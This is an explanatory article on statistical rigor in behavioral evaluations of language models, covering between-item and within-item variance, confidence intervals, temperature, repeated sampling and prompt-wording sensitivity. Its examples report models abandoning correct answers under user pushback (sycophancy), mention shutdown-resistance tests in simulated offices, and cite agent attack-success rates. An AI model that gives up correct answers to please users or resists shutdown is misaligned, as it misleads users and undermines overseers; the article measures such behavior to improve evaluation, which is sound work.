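# Statistical rigor in behavioral evaluations of language models

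## What a behavioral evaluation estimates and where its error comes from

A behavioral evaluation estimates how often a language model shows a given behavior over a set of prompts. The behavior may be refusing requests, flattering the user, siding with the user at the expense of the truth (sycophancy), or resisting shutdown in a simulated office. The result is usually one percentage per model. Developers report these percentages in the documents released with a new model, and outside researchers use them to rank models or argue that a safety problem has grown or shrunk.

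Each percentage is an estimate. A language model picks its words partly at random, so running the same prompts again yields different outputs, and another team writing its own prompts for the same behavior would get a different percentage. Most published work doesn't estimate how much these percentages are likely to vary. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

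### From scenario to percentage

A test starts from a list of items. An item is one scenario or question, considered apart from its exact wording. A template supplies the wording and format, and an item placed in a template makes a prompt. The model builds a response by randomly drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) from a list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different responses each time it is run. A grader then scores each response. It may be a person, a simple text-matching rule, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model. The reported rate is the average of these scores.

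A hypothetical test has 100 scenarios. In each one, the model has given a correct answer and a user disputes it, using an objection written from the same template. Models A and B each produce 20 responses per scenario, or 2,000 per model. The grader scores a response 1 if the model gives in and 0 if it keeps the correct answer. Model A gives in on 24% of responses and model B on 20%.

The meaning of the 24% depends on details that the headline figure leaves out. Statisticians call the rate a study is meant to estimate its target quantity, and a full description of it specifies the items, templates and settings the rate is meant to apply to. A real study similar to the fictional one shows why this description matters. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed short conversations to eleven frontier models about 760,000 times. Each conversation contained a question, an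 answer the model had committed to, one line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. They also ran each conversation without the pushback as a control, and counted only the difference between the two as the effect of pressure. The control is needed because models change their answers even when nobody objects. On the longer arithmetic problems, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer without pushback reached 26%.

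The fictional test has no such control. A abandons a correct answer after 24% of objections, and some of those changes might have happened anyway. Every starting answer in the test is correct, so every change is a mistake. But when a test starts from both correct and wrong answers, a single flip rate combines corrections with capitulations. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation under pressure and repair its errors, while Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view.

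The quantity an evaluation estimates also depends on its grading rules. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic, automates the whole sequence. One language model writes the scenarios, a model plays the user, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behavior. The headline figure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. A threshold of 6 would give a different rate from the same transcripts, and neither rate would be wrong.

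### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from its target quantity because of sampling. If an estimated rate of 24% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, repeated studies would usually give estimates within a few points of the true rate, and occasionally ones six or more points away.

A 95% confidence interval turns that distance into a range. For a reasonably large test, the range runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). The 95% is a property of the method rather than of any single range. Over many repetitions of the study, 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the target quantity.

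A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from it as the observed data. The hypothesis might be, for instance, that two models have the same true rate. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true, which cannot be calculated from the data alone. To compute a p-value, researchers commonly divide the observed distance from the hypothesis by its standard error to get a z-score. A z-score of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.32, which is weak evidence against the hypothesis, and a z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the conventional cutoff.

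All three quantities depend on the standard error, and there is more than one standard error to choose from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows why with an example. Suppose two deterministic models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the models on the same questions would reproduce both scores exactly. But the higher score does not reliably indicate a better model, because some questions suit a model and others do not, so another 100 questions of the same sort would move each score by about five questions.

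### Between-item and within-item variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean, and the standard error of an average comes from the variance of what went into it. In a behavioral evaluation the variance of single responses splits into two parts, by a result that statisticians call the law of total variance:

total variance = between-item variance + within-item variance

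Between-item variance is how much the model's expected score varies from item to item, where the expected score is the average the model would get on an item over endless repetition. Within-item variance is how much the score varies across repeated responses to the same item. Miller bases his formulas on this split, and Wang calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

Two tests can have the same average score but differ in how much scores vary between questions and between repeated attempts at the same question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, describes two groups of reasoning puzzles on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On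 word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, but scores varied a good deal between questions. On puzzles about whether an argument is logically valid, scores varied less between questions and more between attempts.

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between items, or more generally between clusters. A cluster is any group of responses that tend to agree because they have something in common, such as an item or an author. In the fictional test, an intraclass correlation of 0 would mean that model A had the same 24% chance of giving way in each scenario. At 1, A would give way every time in 24 of the scenarios and never in the other 76, so 20 responses to a scenario would carry no more information than one.

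The fictional test has an intraclass correlation of 0.5. For a yes-or-no grade with average rate p, the total variance is p × (1 − p), which for model A is 0.24 × 0.76, or 0.1824. Half of that, 0.0912, is variance between scenarios, and the other half is variance within them. The square root of 0.0912 is about 0.30, so A's rates across scenarios have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points around their average of 24%, with some scenarios near 0% and a few near 100%.

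Few studies have directly measured the intraclass correlation for behavior under pressure, but related measurements suggest that 0.5 is realistic. Wang found that models' question-by-question accuracies on correctness tests fit a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which is concentrated near 0 and 1 and has an intraclass correlation of exactly 0.5. Two papers studied graders, and one of them, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), attributes 55.3% of the variance in two LLM judges' scores to differences between questions and 44.7% to a judge's inconsistency on the same question. The other, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), reports intraclass correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 among ten repeated ratings of one item. In Huang and Zhang's study, the models gave the same verdict in all 21 of their opening answers on most of 240 moral vignettes, which also points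 to a high value. A behavioral test with an intraclass correlation near 0 would be unusual.

Within-item variance also differs across items. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores were stable for scenarios that nearly always or nearly never elicited the behavior, and unstable for those in between. Yes-or-no grades must show this pattern because their variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. This is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1.

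### A fixed list or a wider population

An evaluator must decide whether the result describes only these 100 scenarios or the wider population of scenarios they represent before computing a standard error from the variances. Keller and colleagues call performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy", and performance on all potential questions similar to those in it "generalized accuracy". The same distinction applies to rates of refusal or sycophancy.

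For the fixed list, a repetition of the study would use the same scenarios, so differences among them add no error. The error variance of the estimate is the within-item variance divided by 2,000, the total number of responses. For the population, a repetition would draw 100 new scenarios, so the error variance also includes the between-item variance divided by 100. Many published intervals instead treat the responses as 2,000 independent observations and divide the total variance by 2,000.

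| Calculation for model A | Standard error | 95% interval | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(0.0912 / 2,000) | 0.7 points | 22.7% to 25.3% | these 100 scenarios |
| √(0.0912 / 100 + 0.0912 / 2,000) | 3.1 points | 17.9% to 30.1% | scenarios of this kind |
| √(0.1824 / 2,000) | 1.0 points | 22.1% to 25.9% | neither |

The pooled figure of 1.0 is too large for the fixed list, because it includes differences between scenarios that no repetition would change. It is far too small for the population, because it divides the variance from those differences by 2,000 when only 100 scenarios were drawn. The correct variance for the population is 10.5 times the pooled variance, a ratio known as the design effect. Miller warns against the pooled calculation because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

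The choice can decide what a reader concludes. Suppose A's developer had stated a rate of 28%. As a claim about scenarios of this kind, the observed 24% is 1.3 standard errors away, with a p-value of about 0.20, and the data are compatible with the claim. As a claim about these particular 100 scenarios it is almost six standard errors away and plainly false. The pooled calculation gives a p-value of about 0.00003, and an analyst who applied it to the population would wrongly announce that the developer had misstated the rate. (For model B the two valid standard errors are 0.6 and 2.9 points. Whether A and B differ needs a calculation of its own, because both models faced the same scenarios.)

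NIST's summary shows the same thing with real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the population of similar questions. The textbook formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

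NIST lets evaluators choose the target as long as they state their choice. Wang argues that a fixed list of questions is the right target only when the list itself matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a set of famous open problems. Otherwise, he says, people care about the ability behind the questions, so the confidence interval should include between-item variance. He criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for AI agents, for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone.

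Wang's position seems right for most behavioral evaluations, because hardly anyone is interested in the 100 invented disputes themselves. One exception is when a developer keeps a list of known failures and checks whether each new version of a model still commits them. The correct figure is then 0.7 points.

### Where the items come from

The larger standard error assumes, as Miller states, that the questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Few evaluations choose their questions in anything like this way. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks included items their creators wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by language models, and many did more than one of these. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3%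 took all their items from whatever data were easy to obtain.

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied how much this matters. They argued that no single correct population exists, because the right mix of items depends on the use, and they reweighted the items of four benchmarks to see how scores and rankings changed for models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. When the weights followed clusters of items on which models tended to succeed or fail together, some models moved as many as five places in the ranking. With 100,000 sets of random weights, a model's accuracy on three of the benchmarks shifted by up to 10%.

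The random-weight result is weaker evidence than it looks because drawing weights that way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for computing sampling error. With about a thousand items, the extremes of 100,000 draws would differ by roughly that much by chance. The swing therefore reflects ordinary variance between items, which the population standard error already covers. The cluster weights bear more directly on the assumption because they change which kinds of item count most, although one version keeps only one representative per cluster, which adds noise.

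Huang and Zhang provide stronger evidence that the mix of items matters. They sorted the moral vignettes by how settled each model's opening verdict was. When a user voiced a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control, averaged over all the vignettes. The effect was 91.7 points on the ten vignettes where its opening verdicts had been closely divided, and 17.5 points where they had been unanimous. With the same model and the same pressure, a list split evenly between divided and unanimous cases would have produced an effect of about 55 points. A standard error computed from the original list doesn't reflect this sensitivity, because the formula takes the mix of items as given.

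Items that a language model writes raise a form of the same problem, since the population becomes whatever that model tends to write. When Gupta and colleagues asked several models to generate political questions for a test of bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did. Bloom's published error bars are standard deviations across three suites of 100 conversations. Each suite can bring fresh scenarios, so the bars include some between-item variance, but only for the sort of scenarios that Claude Opus 4.1, the generating model, writes. Three suites are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

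The population standard error is still useful, though in the fictional test it measures something narrower than its name suggests. It estimates how much the 24% would move if the same authors, following the same instructions, wrote another 100 scenarios. The uncertainty about disputes that real users have with model A is therefore at least 3.1 points. It is probably larger, but the test provides no way to estimate how much larger.

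### Templates, judges, settings and versions

The fictional test varied only the items and the repeated responses. It used one template, one grader, and one version of each model at one temperature, though results can vary with all of these. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware as a source of variation, since the same computation can give slightly different results from run to run, along with randomness in the simulated environments where agents work. Some settings change the rate itself. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, favored itself less often when it had more room to reason before answering, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort. Model version matters because most evaluators reach a model through its provider's servers, and the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

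*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) explains why a bigger test does not fix this. The error from each source of variation shrinks only when a study samples that source more times. Using 10,000 scenarios instead of 100 would cut model A's population standard error from 3.1 points to 0.3, but it would not reduce the error from using one template out of the many that would have served equally well. As the test grows, an interval that ignores the template therefore narrows around a value that may be several points off. In Messing's simulations, such intervals missed the target more often as the number of items increased. In his two applications, to safety ratings and political ideology, the conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the ones that included the further sources, so the real uncertainty was two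 to three times as large as the conventional errors indicated.

The largest source of error varies with the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences among items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording accounted for under 3%. On a set of safety ratings, the choice of LLM judge was the largest single source of variance, and prompt wording was again negligible.

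Whether a source of error belongs in the interval depends on the target quantity. Messing draws on generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement concerned with how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. Conditions are random if they could just as well have been different, and their variance belongs in the standard error. If someone chose a condition on purpose, it is fixed, and the result applies only to that condition. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random and the model and temperature as fixed, comparing temperature to the dose of a drug. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory for LLM ratings, also allows prompts and repeated runs to be random, but whether it treats models as random or fixed depends on the researcher's purpose.

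A study can estimate the variance of a random condition only if it tried more than one level of that condition. The fictional test used a single template, so its data contain no information about how much the 24% depends on the phrasing of the user's objection, and its 3.1 points apply only to that phrasing.

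## Choosing the temperature and the number of responses per prompt

The fictional test ran each of its 100 prompts 20 times. Many safety benchmarks run each prompt only once, which here would have required 100 responses instead of 2,000. One response per prompt, at the model's default temperature, is enough to estimate an average rate. Errors on individual scenarios go in both directions, so the estimate is right on average, and the spread of the 100 scores gives a valid standard error for scenarios of this kind. For model A, that standard error is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 20 responses per prompt.

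A single response is weak evidence of how a model behaves on a scenario. If A gives way in its only response, its rate on that scenario could be 10% or 100%. The evaluator also cannot separate within-item from between-item variance, because an item with one score has no spread, and so cannot calculate the standard error for the fixed list of 100 scenarios. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by language models, uses three runs to separate the two variances.

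### How often the verdict changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a repeated prompt gets a different verdict. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request at four temperatures with five random seeds (starting values for the random number generator), giving 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its responses do not all get the same label.

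| Share of prompts that flip | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Flip rates grow with the number of responses. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, the prompt will flip in about 23% of five-response tests and 64% of 20-response tests. Flip rates also overstate how much a model's responses vary. Larsen found that temperature clearly affected stability (Friedman test, p < 0.001), but the average share of responses that matched a prompt's most common label fell only from 97.7% at temperature 0 to 94.2% at temperature 1. Many flips were between neighboring labels. Across the four models, the average flip rate was 24.9%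 with three labels and 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

Some flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, and the judge still labeled nine of those sets inconsistently. Judge noise therefore accounts for at least nine of the model's 81 flips at that temperature, or 11%. The true share could be much higher, since this check covers only prompts whose responses matched exactly. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 50 flips. For Llama, the judge labeled one of 643 identical sets inconsistently, so judge noise varies a good deal between models.

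Larsen also measured how often a single response agrees with the majority verdict, using Llama 3.1 8B and a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B. With all temperatures pooled, one response matched the majority of 20 on 92.5% of prompts. One response matched the majority of five from the same temperature on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, and using three responses at temperature 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the majority includes the response being tested. If the model is evenly split between two verdicts on a prompt, a single response would match the majority of five new responses half the time, but it matches a majority of five that includes it 69% of the time.

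Errors on individual prompts largely cancel in the overall refusal rate, so a 7.5% error rate on prompts puts the overall rate off by less than 7.5 points. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) shows the effect of averaging on personality questionnaires. When 50 models answered the same item twice, 70.5% of the pairs matched exactly, and the standardized answers correlated at only 0.55. But the models' averages over 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915.

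### Frontier models and agents

The models Larsen tested are small and old by current standards, so their flip rates should not be applied to frontier models. Some frontier models now seem far more consistent in refusing plainly harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) sent 19 models 15 biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, five times each. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and four Claude models refused all 75 times. The Claude refusals all came from a content filter, so they are poor evidence of how consistently the models themselves refuse. Other models refused only some of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, refused 34 times out of 75. It could have refused seven of the requests nearly every time and the others never, or refused each of the 15 some of the time.

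Larsen's more general finding, that the small models were least stable on borderline requests, is more likely to carry over. For 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed. This happened for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. The frontier models Huang and Zhang tested likewise gave inconsistent verdicts on some moral vignettes but unanimous verdicts on most.

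Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have more chances to diverge between runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that an agent often gets different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. It draws on tests of 14 frontier models, with each task run five times. The comment argues that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one whose failures vary from run to run, and that an average score hides this difference.

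Two agent benchmarks contain enough data to estimate how much failures concentrate on the same scenarios. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of attack scenarios on one run and 11% at least once in ten runs. For GPT-4o, the rates were 23% and 51%. If failures always fell on the same scenarios, the ten-run rates would equal the one-run rates. If every scenario were equally risky, they would reach 26% and 93%. The Beta distribution that Wang found for correctness scores, which has an intraclass correlation of 0.5, predicts 8% and 51%, a little low for GPT-5.6 Sol and right for GPT-4o. Coding agents in *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) were more consistent. Attacks succeeded on 46.0% of cases in one run, 51.0% at least once in two runs and 55.0% at least once in four. The increase from one run to two implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.8, although some of that correlation comes from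 pooling strong and weak models.

The share of scenarios that fail at least once is a different quantity from the average failure rate. It is suitable when an attacker can keep retrying, but readers can't interpret it unless the evaluator also states the number of runs.

### Miller's rule for the number of responses

The value of further responses follows from the variance formula. Let V be the between-item variance, W the within-item variance, n the number of items and K the number of responses to each. Averaging K responses divides W by K and leaves V alone, so the error variance of the average rate is

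(V + W/K) / n

Miller recommends raising K until W/K is much smaller than V, because more responses then barely change the total variance. He illustrates this with items whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives V = 1/12. An item with success probability x has within-item variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3, so W = 1/6. Since W is twice V, the error variance with K responses is (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one response. Two responses cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

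The fictional test has V = W, so repetition helps less. Infinitely many responses per scenario would halve the variance and lower model A's standard error from 4.3 points to 3.0. Five responses would lower it to 3.3. The evaluator could also reach 3.0 points by writing another 100 scenarios and running all 200 once.

Repetition can help even less than this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, and intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model. They note that repetition could narrow the intervals more at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty.

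If new items cost nothing to write, one response per item is always the most precise use of a fixed number of responses. Items do cost something, especially when experts write or check them. Zhou and colleagues add the cost of an item and the cost of a response to the variance formula, and find that precision for a given budget is greatest at

K = √( (W/V) × (cost of an item / cost of a response) )

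In the fictional test, W/V is 1, so five responses per scenario would be right if a scenario cost 25 times as much as a response. Twenty responses would be right only if it cost 400 times as much. On the programming problems, W/V is smaller, so five runs per problem would be right only if a problem cost roughly 73 to 88 times as much as a run.

Both rules require estimates of V and W, which an evaluator can get from a pilot. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) run 100 random items ten times each and apply Miller's rule to the result. A smaller pilot may be enough, since Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half their problems estimated the intraclass correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average. The variance of the observed item averages still includes some noise from the responses, which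 matters when K is small, so Wang subtracts W/K from it to estimate V.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Lowering the temperature can reduce within-item variance with less compute than sampling more responses. At each step the model gives every candidate token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values shift probability toward the leading candidates, and at 0 the software always picks the top one, which is called greedy decoding.

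Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. In his uniform example, if the answer is a single token, true or false, temperature 0 turns every item with a probability of success above one half into a certain success and every other item into a certain failure. The within-item variance disappears, but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single response at temperature 1 (1/12 + 1/6), so the evaluator gains no precision. The variance is also now all between items, where repeated responses cannot reduce it.

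Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the true average is 2/3, but three quarters of the items lie above one half, so the rate at temperature 0 is 3/4. If model A's rates across scenarios follow Wang's Beta distribution and each decision depends on one token, temperature 0 would lower its average from 24% to about 21%. The standard error would be 4.1 points however many times the evaluator ran each prompt, compared with 3.1 points for 20 responses per prompt at temperature 1.

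Real responses are many tokens long, so the effect of temperature on a behavior is hard to predict. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran a set of safety prompts 100 times each and found that the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In Larsen's data, however, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the small models became less coherent. Wang's measurements support Miller's claim that temperature mostly shifts variance between two sources, differences between questions and randomness in the answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, differences between questions added more noise to model comparisons at temperature 0.2, while randomness in the answers added more at 0.8. The total noise was similar at both temperatures.

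The right temperature is the one used in the situation the result is meant to describe. For a claim about what users experience, this is normally the default temperature. Temperature 0 is appropriate when the product runs at 0.

For tests whose answer is a single token, Miller suggests using the model's probability for that token as the score, which is a better way to remove within-item variance. Few behavioral evaluations can do this, because the behavior shows only in a full written response.

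### Why temperature zero does not repeat exactly

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests hidden in codes, between 12% and 58% of greedy responses repeated exactly from one run to the next.

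*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the main cause, which He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab identified in 2025. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round each intermediate sum, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the response then diverges. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because no random draw is involved.

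Hardware also affects how much responses vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that spreading a model over four graphics processors instead of two generally increased the variation, while calculating in 32-bit precision removed most of it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that engineers can make a model fully repeatable if they accept slower responses, but an evaluator who reaches a model through its provider's servers cannot control this.

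Variation between greedy runs usually has a small effect on a behavioral rate. In the study of coded requests, 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between greedy runs, but the changes nearly canceled out, and each model's main summary measure changed by 0.01 to 0.06. Perfect repeatability would not make the rate more accurate, because the fictional test would still cover only 100 scenarios.

### Which models still accept a temperature

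Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for several leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning switched off. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. Evaluators can still set any temperature for open-weight models they run on their own machines.

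Some services ignore a temperature setting without returning an error to alert the evaluator, so a paper can report a temperature that was never applied. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, does this for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Weidener and colleagues report a temperature of 0.7 for all 19 of their models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of that model's interface.

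Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, now needs the attention that temperature used to get. Defaults change between versions. For example, when a request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without it and Claude Opus 5 uses it, so an evaluator who sends identical requests to both models is also comparing different thinking settings.

### Matching the number of responses to the question

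Published recommendations for the number of responses per prompt differ mainly because they are meant for different target quantities, as model A's standard errors show. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about deployment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals on dangerous biology, ran 52 models ten times on each of 542 prompts. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot of two or three responses and then spending the remaining money on new items.

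| Responses per scenario | Rate for scenarios of this kind | Rate for these 100 scenarios | Rate on one scenario where A gives way half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points | 50 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 22 points |
| 20 | 3.1 points | 0.7 points | 11 points |

Repetition matters most for a conclusion about a single prompt, because no other prompt contributes to it. If A gives way 30% of the time in a scenario, one response would misidentify its more common behavior 30% of the time, the majority of five responses 16% of the time, and the majority of 20 less than 5% of the time. Larsen's advice and the stress-testing advice address this problem. Even 50 responses leave a standard error of 7 points on an evenly split prompt, so estimates that have "settled" are still rough, and a behavior that occurs once in a thousand responses would need far more responses.

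Repetition also matters a great deal when two models are compared on the same items. Similar models tend to do badly on the same items, so much of the between-item variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the randomness in each model's responses does not. Wang measured both sources of error using about 1,000 answers per question on MATH500, a mathematics test. For most pairs of models, the standard error from the choice of questions was less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers. For two versions of a model in training, tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from randomness, and averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and less of the between-item variance may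 cancel when the test measures a behavior such as flattering the user.

Repeating each scenario helps least when estimating the average rate over a population of scenarios. In the fictional test, 100 scenarios run 20 times each gave a standard error of 3.1 points. The same number of responses, 2,000, would have given a standard error of 1.7 points if they had come from 400 scenarios run five times each. Running each scenario 20 times is more useful for finding which disputes make A give way, and for comparing A with B.

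## Varying the wording and format of the prompts

The fictional test used one template. To learn how much model A's 24% depends on the wording of the user's objection, the evaluator has to write several templates and run the scenarios with each one.

A new template can change a score in two ways, even if the question stays the same. First, it can change the model's answer, because the probability of each next token depends on all the text in the prompt, including capitalization, separators and the order of the answer options. If two answers are almost equally likely, a trivial change can switch which one the model gives. Second, it can change how the model phrases the same answer. A model that replies "the second option" instead of "B" may be right, but a text-matching rule that looks for a letter will mark it wrong.

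Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined the effect on probabilities in 11 open models of up to 4 billion parameters. They derived an approximate upper limit on how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning:

difference in log probability ≤ gradient × distance

The distance is the gap between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. The gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to changes in the representation. In the image classifier Liu and Chu used for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together over the first three of its four stages. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70. A high limit on the difference in probabilities does not prove that they differ much, but when Liu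 and Chu forced the distance to zero at one layer, the measured sensitivity fell.

### Early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They sampled 10 plausible formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and defined the spread as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. If the formats' scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of 10 is about three standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

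Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied wording instead of formatting. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, mostly with instructions that a language model had paraphrased and people had checked. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's average performance by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found a pair of paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Some such pairs would occur by chance, since a typical task had more than 15,000 pairs and each score came from only 100 samples. But a test on all the paraphrases together found significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks.

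Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluators to test models with many prompts and summarize the scores in a way that fits the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who wants to know how a model performs in general can use the average over prompts, while a team building a product around a single instruction can use the score on the best prompt, because the team can choose which prompt to use.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found similar problems with political opinions. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, each answered on a four-point scale of agreement with no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options without requiring the model to choose one, even the most compliant of ten models gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time. Most earlier studies had added an instruction that forced a choice. Röttger and colleagues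 kept such an instruction and reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions depending on the wording, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

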